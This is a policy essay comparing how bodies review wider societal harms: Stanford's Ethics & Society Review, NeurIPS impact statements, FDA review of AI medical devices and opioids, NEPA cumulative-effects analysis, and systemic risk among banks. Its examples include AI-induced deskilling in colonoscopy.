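Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and all were willing to go through the review again. But 37% of those whom the board had passed without further questions would do so only if HAI required it. Overall, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that figure, so the true share could be well under half. The survey also left out the six large grants, where the board had intervened most.

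Interviews with 16 researchers suggested that the review had a more modest effect. Only four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One team studying buildings and well-being considered making privacy its main research question after a strong reaction from the panel. Six others expected the review to shape their work later. Another researcher thought the review could have changed the project, but had already collected the data the panel asked about.

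One engineer said the team had spent time thinking up harmful uses of its technology because the panel would read the statement: "We don't want to be embarrassed". Another found the extra rounds "a little bit like busy work" and could not see how the ESR differed from an IRB. Several wanted more help judging how serious a risk was. Most interviewees agreed that the board should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, but engineers were more hesitant. One worried that funders would end up adding a score for social good to the score for scientific merit.

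Bernstein and colleagues could not show that the review had prevented any harm. They interviewed researchers between December 2020 and February 2021, when some projects had barely begun, and they had no comparison group. They had no record of what participants thought about ethics beforehand, and a few had applied partly because of the ESR, so the sample may have been unusually sympathetic. They also did not test whether different reviewers would have raised the same concerns. The study shows that a board can get researchers to discuss harm to society and occasionally to redesign a project, with a burden that the researchers find acceptable.

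### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In the same year, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, tried the simpler approach of requiring researchers to discuss in every paper the possible positive and negative consequences of their work for society. In very theoretical papers, they could write that this was not applicable.

The organisers were unclear about the consequences of a poor broader impact statement. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that one page of guidance ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the conference sent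 only 13 papers to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words. Around 10% of authors effectively opted out, ranging from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Statements contained on average 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Counting words is a crude way to measure candour, but Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely and also found some that listed only benefits. Other authors discussed technical limitations without saying how they might affect anyone, or argued that the consequences were hard to discuss because they depended on how people used the method. That last argument has some merit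 for a general method with many possible uses.

Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier British experiment that helps explain the difference from Stanford. When a research council asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their projects, including risks to society, most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Applicants said they felt "out of their depth", and those who handled larger effects better had brought in specialists from other fields. NeurIPS also left most authors to work alone, whereas the ESR assigned at least two readers to every proposal it reviewed, one of them from another discipline.

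NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed negative societal impacts. NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and tells authors to consider potential harms, but they need not write a section about them. In 2020 the statement did not count towards the page limit, but a discussion of harms in the main text now does, which leaves less room for the science. The conference lists eight areas of particular concern, including surveillance, discrimination, deception and the environment, but not job losses or concentration of power. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but cannot reject it, although the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

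### The board's reach by 2026

The ESR has lasted longer than the NeurIPS statement. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the board had reviewed more than 160 proposals, covering over $67 million of AI research. The most common risks were bias (in 80% of HAI's projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). Job losses, damage to public knowledge and concentration of power were not among the seven most common.

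The letter also describes the clearest case of a review having effects beyond one project. An example in the ESR's template helped researchers who planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realise that someone could use their tool to develop poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the board for advice. The board then began developing a general framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

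HAI still requires the review, but mainly for small projects. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and lists the board's recommendation as the last of seven selection criteria. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) reports that 272 teams applied in the previous round and 29 won a total of $2.17 million. If the board saw only the likely winners, as it did in its first year, about nine in ten applicant teams wrote a statement that no panel discussed with them.

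The founders hoped that other universities would adopt the process. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) mentions pools of experts at Northeastern, Pittsburgh and Utah whom researchers can consult, but these experts offer advice and do not withhold funding. Stanford University (2023) reported that other programmes on its campus were exploring the ESR and that several major technology companies were using it as a model.

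Staff time limits how far the board can grow. Magnus has said that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that staff or junior researchers could screen out about half the proposals before professors read them.

A national funder could do much more. The CHIPS and Science Act, a US law, directs the NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges proposals, according to UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024). NSF applicants already have to describe how their work could benefit society. In its letter, Stanford HAI proposed also asking them how it could harm society, and recruiting reviewers qualified to assess their answers. This would correct the imbalance that the Common Rule creates in IRB review, but at the funding stage.

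### Researchers inside companies

Even a national funder's review would not cover research that companies pay for themselves. Conferences review some of that research. About 39% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020 had at least one author from industry, and the longest impact statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. But a company can release a model without submitting a paper anywhere. Neither a grant panel nor a conference then reviews the model, which leaves the review largely to the company's own safety tests.

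For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers who work for companies and publish their results. They identified four things that affect whether such researchers consider harm to society: their relationship with product teams, a company culture that rewards innovation and speed, disagreements and misconceptions about what societal impact means, and a lack of tools and support. The relationship with product teams matters most for general-purpose AI, because a company can put research findings into a product quickly. A university panel may have years to influence a technology before anyone sells it, while a company's researchers may have very little time, and someone else may decide whether to release the product.

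Deng and colleagues designed an impact assessment form with these researchers and 16 people experienced in such assessments, then tried it for a week with 15 research interns at a large US technology company. The trial showed strengths and weaknesses in the form, but could not show whether the company would delay or change a product because of what an intern wrote.

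## The FDA: medical devices and opioids

Unlike university panels and conferences, the FDA can keep a company's product off the market. For a medical device, it weighs benefits and harms to the health of the people the device is meant for. It also considers overdoses and infections among people who never had a prescription when it reviews an opioid painkiller. This wider scope for opioids did not come from research ethics, since the FDA's rule for the IRBs that review clinical trials contains the same long-range effects clause as the Common Rule.

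### The standard for devices

Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, the FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective in three respects:

- It considers the people "for whose use the device is represented or intended".
- It considers the conditions of use that the label prescribes, recommends or suggests.
- It weighs any probable benefit to health from using the device against any probable risk of injury or illness "from such use".

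This standard limits which benefits count, as well as which harms. An IRB can count knowledge that helps society in a study's favour, but the device statute mentions only benefits to health from using the device. On a plain reading, if software relieved a national shortage of radiologists, that would not count as a benefit. The device standard is therefore narrower than the IRB's, but more consistent in how it treats benefits and harms.

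The FDA's regulation applying the statute is slightly broader. It adds the reliability of the device and lists the same considerations "among other relevant factors," a phrase that a lawyer might argue includes effects on society. But the regulation defines a safe device as one whose probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. An agency also cannot give itself more authority than Congress gave it.

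### How the question narrows in practice

A company largely decides what the FDA will review when it states what its product is for. (European product-safety law, on which the EU AI Act builds, also starts from the intended purpose.) According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for running a clinic, keeping patient records or encouraging a healthy lifestyle. Congress also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the basis of the advice themselves.

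In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the feature did not need FDA review. The FDA does not review general commercial chatbots, though many people use them for their health. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. The FDA would have to review a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, but not a general chatbot that a depressed person uses.

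The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices are in the middle class. Their makers usually have to show only that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a route called 510(k) after a section of the law. A reviewer compares the two products' intended use, technology and performance. If the new product would have the same undesirable effect on the health system as the older one, the comparison gives the reviewer no reason to object.

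UpDoc, a program that talks with adults who have type 2 diabetes and helps them adjust their insulin, took this route. The FDA compared it with d-Nav, an earlier system that recommends insulin doses. According to *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the agency cleared UpDoc in December 2025 without clinical testing and filed it as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation written for devices that calculate lung function. That may be reasonable for the dosing arithmetic, which follows fixed rules that the patient's doctor sets. But a comparison with a dose calculator gives a reviewer little reason to consider what happens to diabetes care when software takes over conversations that patients used to have with nurses.

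The rules on evidence narrow the question further. The FDA relies on "valid scientific evidence", which ranges from controlled trials to well-documented case histories. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions can raise suspicion about a device, but they cannot show that it is safe or effective. For the riskiest devices, the statute requires the agency to consider the "least burdensome" way of showing that they work. These rules are sensible for judging a product, but a change that takes years to appear across many hospitals will rarely show up in the evidence a company submits before it starts selling the device.

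### How much evidence the FDA has

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and about three-quarters were in radiology.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, including three of the 1,059 radiology devices. Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Only three measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities.

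Three is probably an undercount. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed a trial that a hospital ran after the device went on sale. They also note that the FDA receives safety reports it does not publish. Still, the true number would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. They cite an analysis of 950 AI devices that linked 6% to recalls, with nearly half of those recalls coming within a year of clearance. So the FDA does catch some faulty products, but it often has little direct evidence that the others make patients healthier, which is part of its job to assess.

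### The polyp detector

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The FDA authorised the first such product, GI Genius, in April 2021. In the main analysis of the trial behind that decision, which covered 263 patients, doctors found confirmed adenomas or cancers in 55.1% of patients with the software and 42.0% without it. Doctors took more biopsies with the software, but the trial reported no adverse events from them. This is an easy case under the device standard, although the trial did not measure whether the software prevented cancers.

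*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who had got used to such software performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, after which the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

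| Examinations | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

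The likely explanation is that the doctors had begun to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and something else could have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, nearly three-quarters more than before, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The bottom row of the table also suggests that something else changed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, which would be odd if the software helps and only the doctors' unaided skill had changed. Three months is also too short to tell whether the decline would continue or whether practice would reverse it. The study makes deskilling plausible, but the true effect could be much larger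 or smaller than 6 points.

If the effect is real, patients as a whole gain only if doctors have the software often enough. Suppose the software raises detection from 28% to 36%, but doctors who are used to it find adenomas in only 22% of patients without it. If a share *p* of examinations use the software, average detection is 36*p* + 22(1 − *p*) per cent, which exceeds the original 28% only if *p* is above 6/14, or about 43%. A hospital with one machine for five examination rooms could therefore find fewer adenomas than before it bought the machine, even though the detection rate was higher in examinations that used it.

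Device review would have difficulty accounting for this harm. The harmed patient's doctor did not use the device on her, so she is not one of the people it is intended for, and her examination does not take place under the labelled conditions of use. A reviewer could argue that her missed adenoma resulted from the use of the software on earlier patients, but the statute covers only injury or illness "from such use", which seems to mean use on the patient at risk. A second polyp detector in 510(k) review would be compared with one that has the same effect on doctors. Later safety reports would not help much either, because nobody reports a missed adenoma as a device fault when the device was not in use.

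A controlled trial could even hide the problem if the same doctors examine patients with and without the software. If their unaided skill declines during the trial, their results without the software get worse, and the software looks better by comparison. In the Polish data, the software seems to add 2.9 points if one compares only the two later groups.

The FDA has taken one step in this direction by requiring polyp detectors to carry a label warning against over-reliance on the device. The warning is mainly meant to protect patients whose doctors stop looking carefully while the software is running. The statute also allows the agency to require patient registries and monitoring after sale for devices in the middle risk class. A registry that recorded each doctor's detection rate with and without the software would be enough to measure deskilling. *The illusion of safety* (Abulibdeh, Celi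 and Sejdić, 2025) calls for checks after deployment to cover "workforce impact" as well as patient outcomes. But the agency may require registries and monitoring only to assure the safety and effectiveness of the device itself, and a company could object that its device works exactly as labelled.

### Generative AI devices since November 2024

In November 2024 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee spent two days on medical devices that use generative AI. It discussed testing before sale on the first day and, according to the FDA's summary, focused on monitoring after sale on the second. After another meeting a year later, the agency published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the paper is not guidance, even in draft, and takes no position on whether the agency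 would need new legal powers.

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, summarises the FDA's proposals. The FDA would rate a function by how much it directs or takes action, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. This is a reasonable way to rank the danger to a patient, but it would not account for deskilling, which develops because the outputs are usually correct and doctors learn to trust them.

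Because nobody can test every question a patient might ask a chatbot, the paper also suggests assessing a chatbot's competence roughly as doctors are assessed, through exams, supervision and public reporting. Developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. But the FDA would still review each finished device rather than the underlying model, so it might not notice if fifty devices had the same weakness. The same problem arises when employers share a hiring algorithm.

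The paper's most important question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. A pilot called TEMPO already tries something similar. Reuter (2026), in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*, reports that devices in the pilot are exempt from certain requirements before sale while their makers collect data from real use. Another participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Monitoring is probably the best opportunity for device review to detect effects on doctors and hospitals, because those effects appear only with use, but whether it detects them depends on what companies must measure. Congress has told the FDA to report on any new powers it would need to oversee AI devices after deployment.

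It is unclear whether the agency has authorised a generative AI device. In September 2026 a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. But McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June UpDoc announced clearance of what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. Innolitics found no language model named in the public record of the December clearance and could not tell whether the announcement referred to that clearance or a newer one. Perhaps the FDA regards the fixed dosing rules as the device and the conversation as a way of collecting data for them. The agency's policy is still at an early stage. Companies, patients and health providers sent it hundreds of comments on the discussion paper, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

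### How the FDA came to count harm to non-patients

The FDA also looks first at the patient's safety when it reviews drugs. It must refuse a new drug unless tests show that it is safe under the conditions on its proposed label. For most drugs, the people at risk are those who take them as prescribed. Opioids also endanger others, because patients share or sell their tablets, relatives steal them and children swallow them. In 2017, about 47,600 people in the United States died of overdoses involving opioids, and about 17,000 of those deaths involved prescription opioids.

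Opana ER was a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone, made by Endo Pharmaceuticals. People who misused it often crushed and snorted the tablets, so in 2012 Endo introduced a harder tablet that was more difficult to snort. Some people found ways to dissolve and inject it. In 2015 there was an HIV outbreak in Scott County, a rural part of Indiana that previously had only a few cases a year. *HIV Infection Linked to Injection Use of Oxymorphone in Indiana* (Peters et al., 2016) reported 181 infections in a year. About 88% of those infected said they had injected extended-release oxymorphone.

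In March 2017 an FDA advisory committee voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. On 8 June the agency asked Endo to withdraw it, the first time it had tried to remove an opioid from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo replied that the request did not cast doubt on the drug's safety or effectiveness when taken as prescribed. That was more or less true, and it shows how far the FDA had moved from judging drugs by their labelled conditions of use. Endo nevertheless agreed in July to stop selling the drug.

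A week later the National Academies published *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), which the FDA had commissioned the year before. Its committee recommended a "systems approach", in which the agency would assess each opioid as part of a system that includes households, other painkillers and the illegal drug market. The FDA would consider pain relief and side effects in patients, but also whether tablets reach other people, whether users move on to heroin, and whether injection spreads HIV and hepatitis C. It would also have to consider how restrictions affect people in pain, who might suffer or turn to illegal drugs if they lost access. The report came after the FDA's decision on Opana ER, but it provided a general rationale for that decision.

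The FDA set out its own version in June 2019, in draft guidance called *Opioid Analgesic Drugs: Considerations for Benefit-Risk Assessment Framework*. It told companies that it would consider misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among patients and others, and that it wanted to know whether a new opioid had advantages over existing treatments. The comparison with existing treatments was a significant addition, because a drug normally has to be safe and effective but not better than its competitors.

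### The disputed legal basis

The case against this wider test relies on the wording of the statute. The FDA can withdraw a drug if it is unsafe under the conditions of use on which the agency based its approval. Stealing a tablet, dissolving it and injecting it plainly falls outside those conditions. If Congress had wanted the FDA to protect the whole population from prescription drugs, it could have written that into drug law, as it did in tobacco law.

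Patricia Zettler, Margaret Foster Riley and Aaron Kesselheim defend the broader reading in *Implementing a Public Health Perspective in FDA Drug Regulation* (2018). The law does not define "safe", and the FDA has long interpreted it to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency had also sometimes considered risks to people other than the patient. In 2009, for instance, it required a prominent warning on testosterone gels because children were absorbing the hormone from the skin of men who used them. Congress has given the broader reading some support too. A 2007 law on managing drug risks includes overdose and abuse in its definition of an adverse drug experience, and a 2018 law allows the FDA to require special packaging or disposal systems for drugs that carry a serious risk of overdose or abuse.

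These laws are good evidence that the agency may consider abuse when it decides how companies sell an opioid, but weaker evidence that it may refuse or withdraw a drug that works well for patients who follow the label. No court had to rule on the question because Endo complied with the agency's request. A company that fought a similar request today would have a better chance of winning, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes.

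### Whether the wider test changed decisions

Opana ER is the clearest case of a changed decision, because the harm that led the FDA to act came almost entirely from misuse. But the agency had considered abuse before it had a framework for doing so. In 2013 it refused to allow generic copies of the original OxyContin, which was easier to crush than its replacement. The Opana decision was also narrow, since a generic copy of the older, crushable version stayed on the market.

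Later decisions are harder to interpret. In November 2018 the FDA approved Dsuvia, a tablet containing sufentanil, despite objections that the country did not need another extremely strong opioid. The commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, pointed to its value for wounded soldiers and to rules that confined it to supervised medical settings. He also acknowledged that the agency needed a clearer way to take the opioid crisis into account. In January 2020 an advisory committee voted 27 to 0 against another new opioid, oxycodegol, and its maker abandoned the application. The members worried about both abuse and gaps in the safety data, so they might have rejected it under the ordinary test. Later that year the FDA approved oliceridine, an injection for use in hospitals and similar settings.

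The wider test has probably affected how people obtain and dispose of opioids more than which opioids the FDA approves. Dsuvia and oliceridine are used only where staff can control them, so few doses should end up in people's homes. Since March 2025, makers of opioids for home use have had to supply pharmacies, on request, with prepaid envelopes for returning unused tablets. The envelopes do little for the patient, who has usually finished treatment, but they may protect a teenager in the same house. In July 2025 the agency also ordered new label warnings about long-term use, but these mainly protect patients and would have been possible under the old test.

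### Tobacco and the population as a whole

Congress settled the legal question for tobacco. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes under its drug and device powers, partly because those powers would have required the agency to ban cigarettes as unsafe. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 therefore created a different test. Before a new tobacco product goes on sale, the FDA must decide whether it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", considering risks and benefits to "the population as a whole, including users and nonusers". It must consider how likely existing users are to quit and how likely non-users are to start. The FDA can therefore authorise an e-cigarette that harms all its users if enough smokers switch to it from something worse, or refuse one that is safer than smoking if it attracts too many teenagers.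 It has used this test to refuse applications for more than a million flavoured products. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that the agency had unfairly changed its demands for evidence in two such refusals, although it sent a remaining issue back to the lower court. Nobody in that case disputed that the FDA could count harm to teenagers who had never smoked, but its authority to count this kind of harm remains uncertain for opioids.

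### Why a wider remit was workable

The FDA could extend its review of opioids because the additional harms resembled those it already knew how to assess. Overdoses appear in death certificates and hospital records, and almost everyone agrees that an overdose is a harm. Deaths, infections and pain relief are all matters of health, so the agency could weigh the harms against the benefit without having to decide how many jobs a gain in health was worth or whose idea of a good society to adopt.

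The FDA could also trace harm to a product. Surveys of people entering addiction treatment recorded which painkillers they had misused and how they had taken them, so the agency could see that injection had become more common with the new formulation of Opana ER. Each infection from injecting the drug depended on decisions by several people after it left the pharmacy, but the FDA had a remedy aimed at one company and one formulation. The causal chain was longer than an IRB is allowed to consider, but the evidence for it was strong.

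Counting deaths from one product can mislead. When a harder-to-crush OxyContin replaced the original in 2010, many people who had misused the drug switched to heroin. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) estimated that each death the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death. A reviewer who compared the two tablets would have preferred the new one, and would have been right about misuse of the tablet itself. This is why the National Academies' committee wanted the FDA to model the whole system. But such models depend on predicting how people will behave when a drug becomes scarce or harder to abuse, and those predictions are much less certain than a count of past deaths.

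Deskilling among doctors meets most of the same conditions. It affects health, hospitals can measure each doctor's detection rate, and they know when they installed the software. The main obstacle is the device statute, which Congress could amend without asking the FDA to judge anything outside medicine. Proposals for an FDA-like agency for AI face a harder problem, because much of the harm people fear from general-purpose models would not appear in health records.

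## Environmental review and bank supervision

In its opioid reviews, the FDA counts overdoses among people who never had a prescription, but it still judges one drug at a time. Some harms come from many projects or firms together, even though none looks dangerous alone. US environmental law dealt with this by broadening what officials consider when they review each project. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments took a different approach to banks and created separate bodies to watch the whole financial system.

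### What the National Environmental Policy Act requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, applies to projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. Before an agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement describing the effects and the feasible alternatives. If the agency expects no significant effects, or doesn't know whether there will be any, it writes a shorter assessment. Agencies can also exempt types of action that normally do little harm.

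The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study environmental damage, but not to avoid it. An agency can report that a new road would destroy a wetland and then build the road, unless another law forbids it. In the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Environmental impact statements still make the damage public, and opponents can ask a court to cancel an approval that rests on an inadequate statement. Many disputes over the Act are therefore about what a statement has to cover.

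### Cumulative effects from 1978 to 2026

For more than 40 years, environmental reviews used definitions of effects from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued in 1978. The council's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022) quotes the original definitions. Direct effects happen at the same time and place as the project. Indirect effects come later or farther away but are still reasonably foreseeable. A cumulative impact is the project's effects added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever undertakes them. Actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant" can build up to such an impact over the years.

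Suppose a river can absorb 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day before its fish start to die. Ten mines already release 10 kilograms each a day, and an eleventh wants federal approval to do the same. A reviewer who considered only the new mine would find little wrong, because it would use just a tenth of the river's capacity. But together the eleven mines would release 110 kilograms a day, enough to start killing fish. The agency has to know about the other ten mines even though it is reviewing only the new one.

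This definition changed three times in less than five years. In 2020, during President Trump's first term, the council repealed it. The new rule required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between project and effect, and agencies were generally to ignore effects that were "remote in time, geographically remote, or the product of a lengthy causal chain". In 2022, under President Biden, the council restored the substance of the old wording. Opponents warned of longer reviews, and the council answered that nobody had supplied data showing that the wider analysis took more time. The council also thought that agencies still had to consider foreseeable cumulative effects while the definition was gone, so the repeal may have had less effect than either side supposed.

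In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its National Environmental Policy Act regulations, effective 11 April. It did so because President Trump had revoked a 1977 order by President Carter. Without that order, according to the council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), it had no authority to bind other agencies. The decision had little to do with cumulative effects. The council received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026 without changes. The Act still applies, but each agency now writes its own procedures.

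### The Utah railway

By then the Supreme Court had also narrowed what the Act requires. In 2020 a group of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, for permission to build 88 miles of track. The line would connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national rail network. Trucks were carrying the basin's oil out over narrow mountain roads, and trains could take much more of it to Gulf Coast refineries.

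The board's impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages with its appendices. It analysed the damage that building and running the railway could do to wetlands, wildlife and air quality. It noted that drilling in Utah and refining on the coast would probably increase, but did not fully analyse either. The board said that it had no control over wells or refineries, that future drilling was speculative, and that nobody knew which refineries would take the oil.

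The board roughly estimated that, depending on the market, the additional oil could cause greenhouse gas emissions equal to between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world total. Sweden and Ireland each emit about 0.1%. The board approved the railway in December 2021. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval, partly because it found that the board should have studied the drilling and refining more thoroughly.

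On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. Kavanaugh, writing for five of the justices, reasoned mainly that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far its review should extend, and that the Act is about the "proposed action", which here meant 88 miles of track. Distant effects of the track itself can count, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downstream. But in Kavanaugh's view a well or a refinery is a separate project, which breaks the chain of causation even if its effects are foreseeable and even if nobody would have built it without the railway. He added that the board does not regulate wells or refineries.

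This is close to the causal proximity test that SACHRP proposed for research review, and it has a similar weakness. The board approved the line because of its "substantial transportation and economic benefits", which depend largely on people drilling, shipping and selling more oil. The board could therefore count the drilling in the railway's favor without having to study the pollution.

The idea of a broken chain comes from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, where it is called proximate cause. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court (Part III)* (2024), published before the ruling, argued that the comparison was misplaced because the two areas of law have different purposes. I find this persuasive up to a point, because a defendant who loses a tort case has to pay for the harm, while an agency that looks further ahead only has to write a longer report. Kavanaugh answered that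 longer reports are expensive too. In the opinion, he blamed them, and the lawsuits over them, for delaying or preventing railways, wind farms, housing and data centres.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. US railways must carry any goods on reasonable request, so the board could not have refused the line because of the oil or limited how much oil it carried. An agency does not have to study harms that it has no legal power to prevent. By the same logic, an agency with more power to prevent a harm has more of a duty to consider it. Sotomayor's argument seems the better one, because it ties the review to what the reviewer can do with the findings. But it depends on how an agency reads its own powers, and one board member had dissented from the approval, arguing that the board could refuse a railway whose whole purpose was to increase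 oil production.

### What the ruling means for reviewers

Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, read the decision as letting an agency leave out another project's effects if that project is separate in time or place or is outside the agency's control. According to *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon*, the new test would have sharply limited or ruled out at least two of the three supplementary statements that the government had to prepare for the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and would have made an analysis of the greenhouse gases from producing and burning the oil optional.

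ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, points out that nothing in the opinion stops an agency from studying more than the minimum, and that courts should defer to that choice too. The government, however, has encouraged agencies to do less. In non-binding guidance from September 2025, quoted in Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*, it told them that they need only consider the "proposed action at hand".

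The law on cumulative effects is less certain. The Utah case was about new projects that the railway would encourage, whereas the eleventh mine on the river adds its own pollution to what is already there. Duquesne Law's *NEPA, Reconsidered* concludes that the ruling narrows the use of cumulative effects without eliminating it. An agency could probably still treat the ten existing mines as part of the river's present condition. Its legal position would be weaker if it rejected the first mine because ten more might follow.

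The Supreme Court has said that a flawed environmental impact statement need not cancel an approval unless the agency might have decided differently with a better one, so even a bad omission may now have no consequence. Congress may also tighten the deadlines for reviews. *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November 2026 to move towards debate on a bill that would do this. Critics object that the bill would narrow access to the courts.

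### Why safe banks can be unsafe together

Banks have a version of the river problem, but their actions also affect one another. A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it sold everything at its current value and paid its debts. Regulators require capital to be at least some percentage of assets, so that the bank can absorb losses. (Real rules give riskier assets more weight, which this example ignores.)

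Suppose five banks each have assets of $100 billion, made up of $60 billion in loans and $40 billion of the same bond. Each owes $90 billion, which leaves $10 billion of capital, and each must keep its capital at 10% of its assets. Then one bank loses $1 billion on its loans. Its capital falls to $9 billion, which supports only $90 billion of assets, so it sells $9 billion of bonds and repays debt with the money. If only one bank does this, the price of the bond hardly moves and the bank meets its capital requirement again.

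If all five banks have the same loss, they try to sell $45 billion of the bond at once. Suppose the price drops 5% before any of them finds a buyer, then another 5% as they try to sell more. The table shows one bank's figures in billions of dollars.

| Stage | Assets | Debt | Capital | Capital ratio | Bonds it needs to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| After the loan loss | 99 | 90 | 9 | 9.1% | 9 |
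| After the bond falls 5% | 97 | 90 | 7 | 7.2% | 27 |
| After it falls another 5% | 95.1 | 90 | 5.1 | 5.4% | 44.1 |

By the last stage the bank has only $36.1 billion of bonds left, so it cannot get back to 10% by selling them. Most of its losses came from trying to sell bonds rather than from the bad loans. The size of the price falls is an assumption, and calm buyers with plenty of cash could stop the process early. But no bank acted foolishly, and a supervisor who looked at only one bank would have told it to sell.

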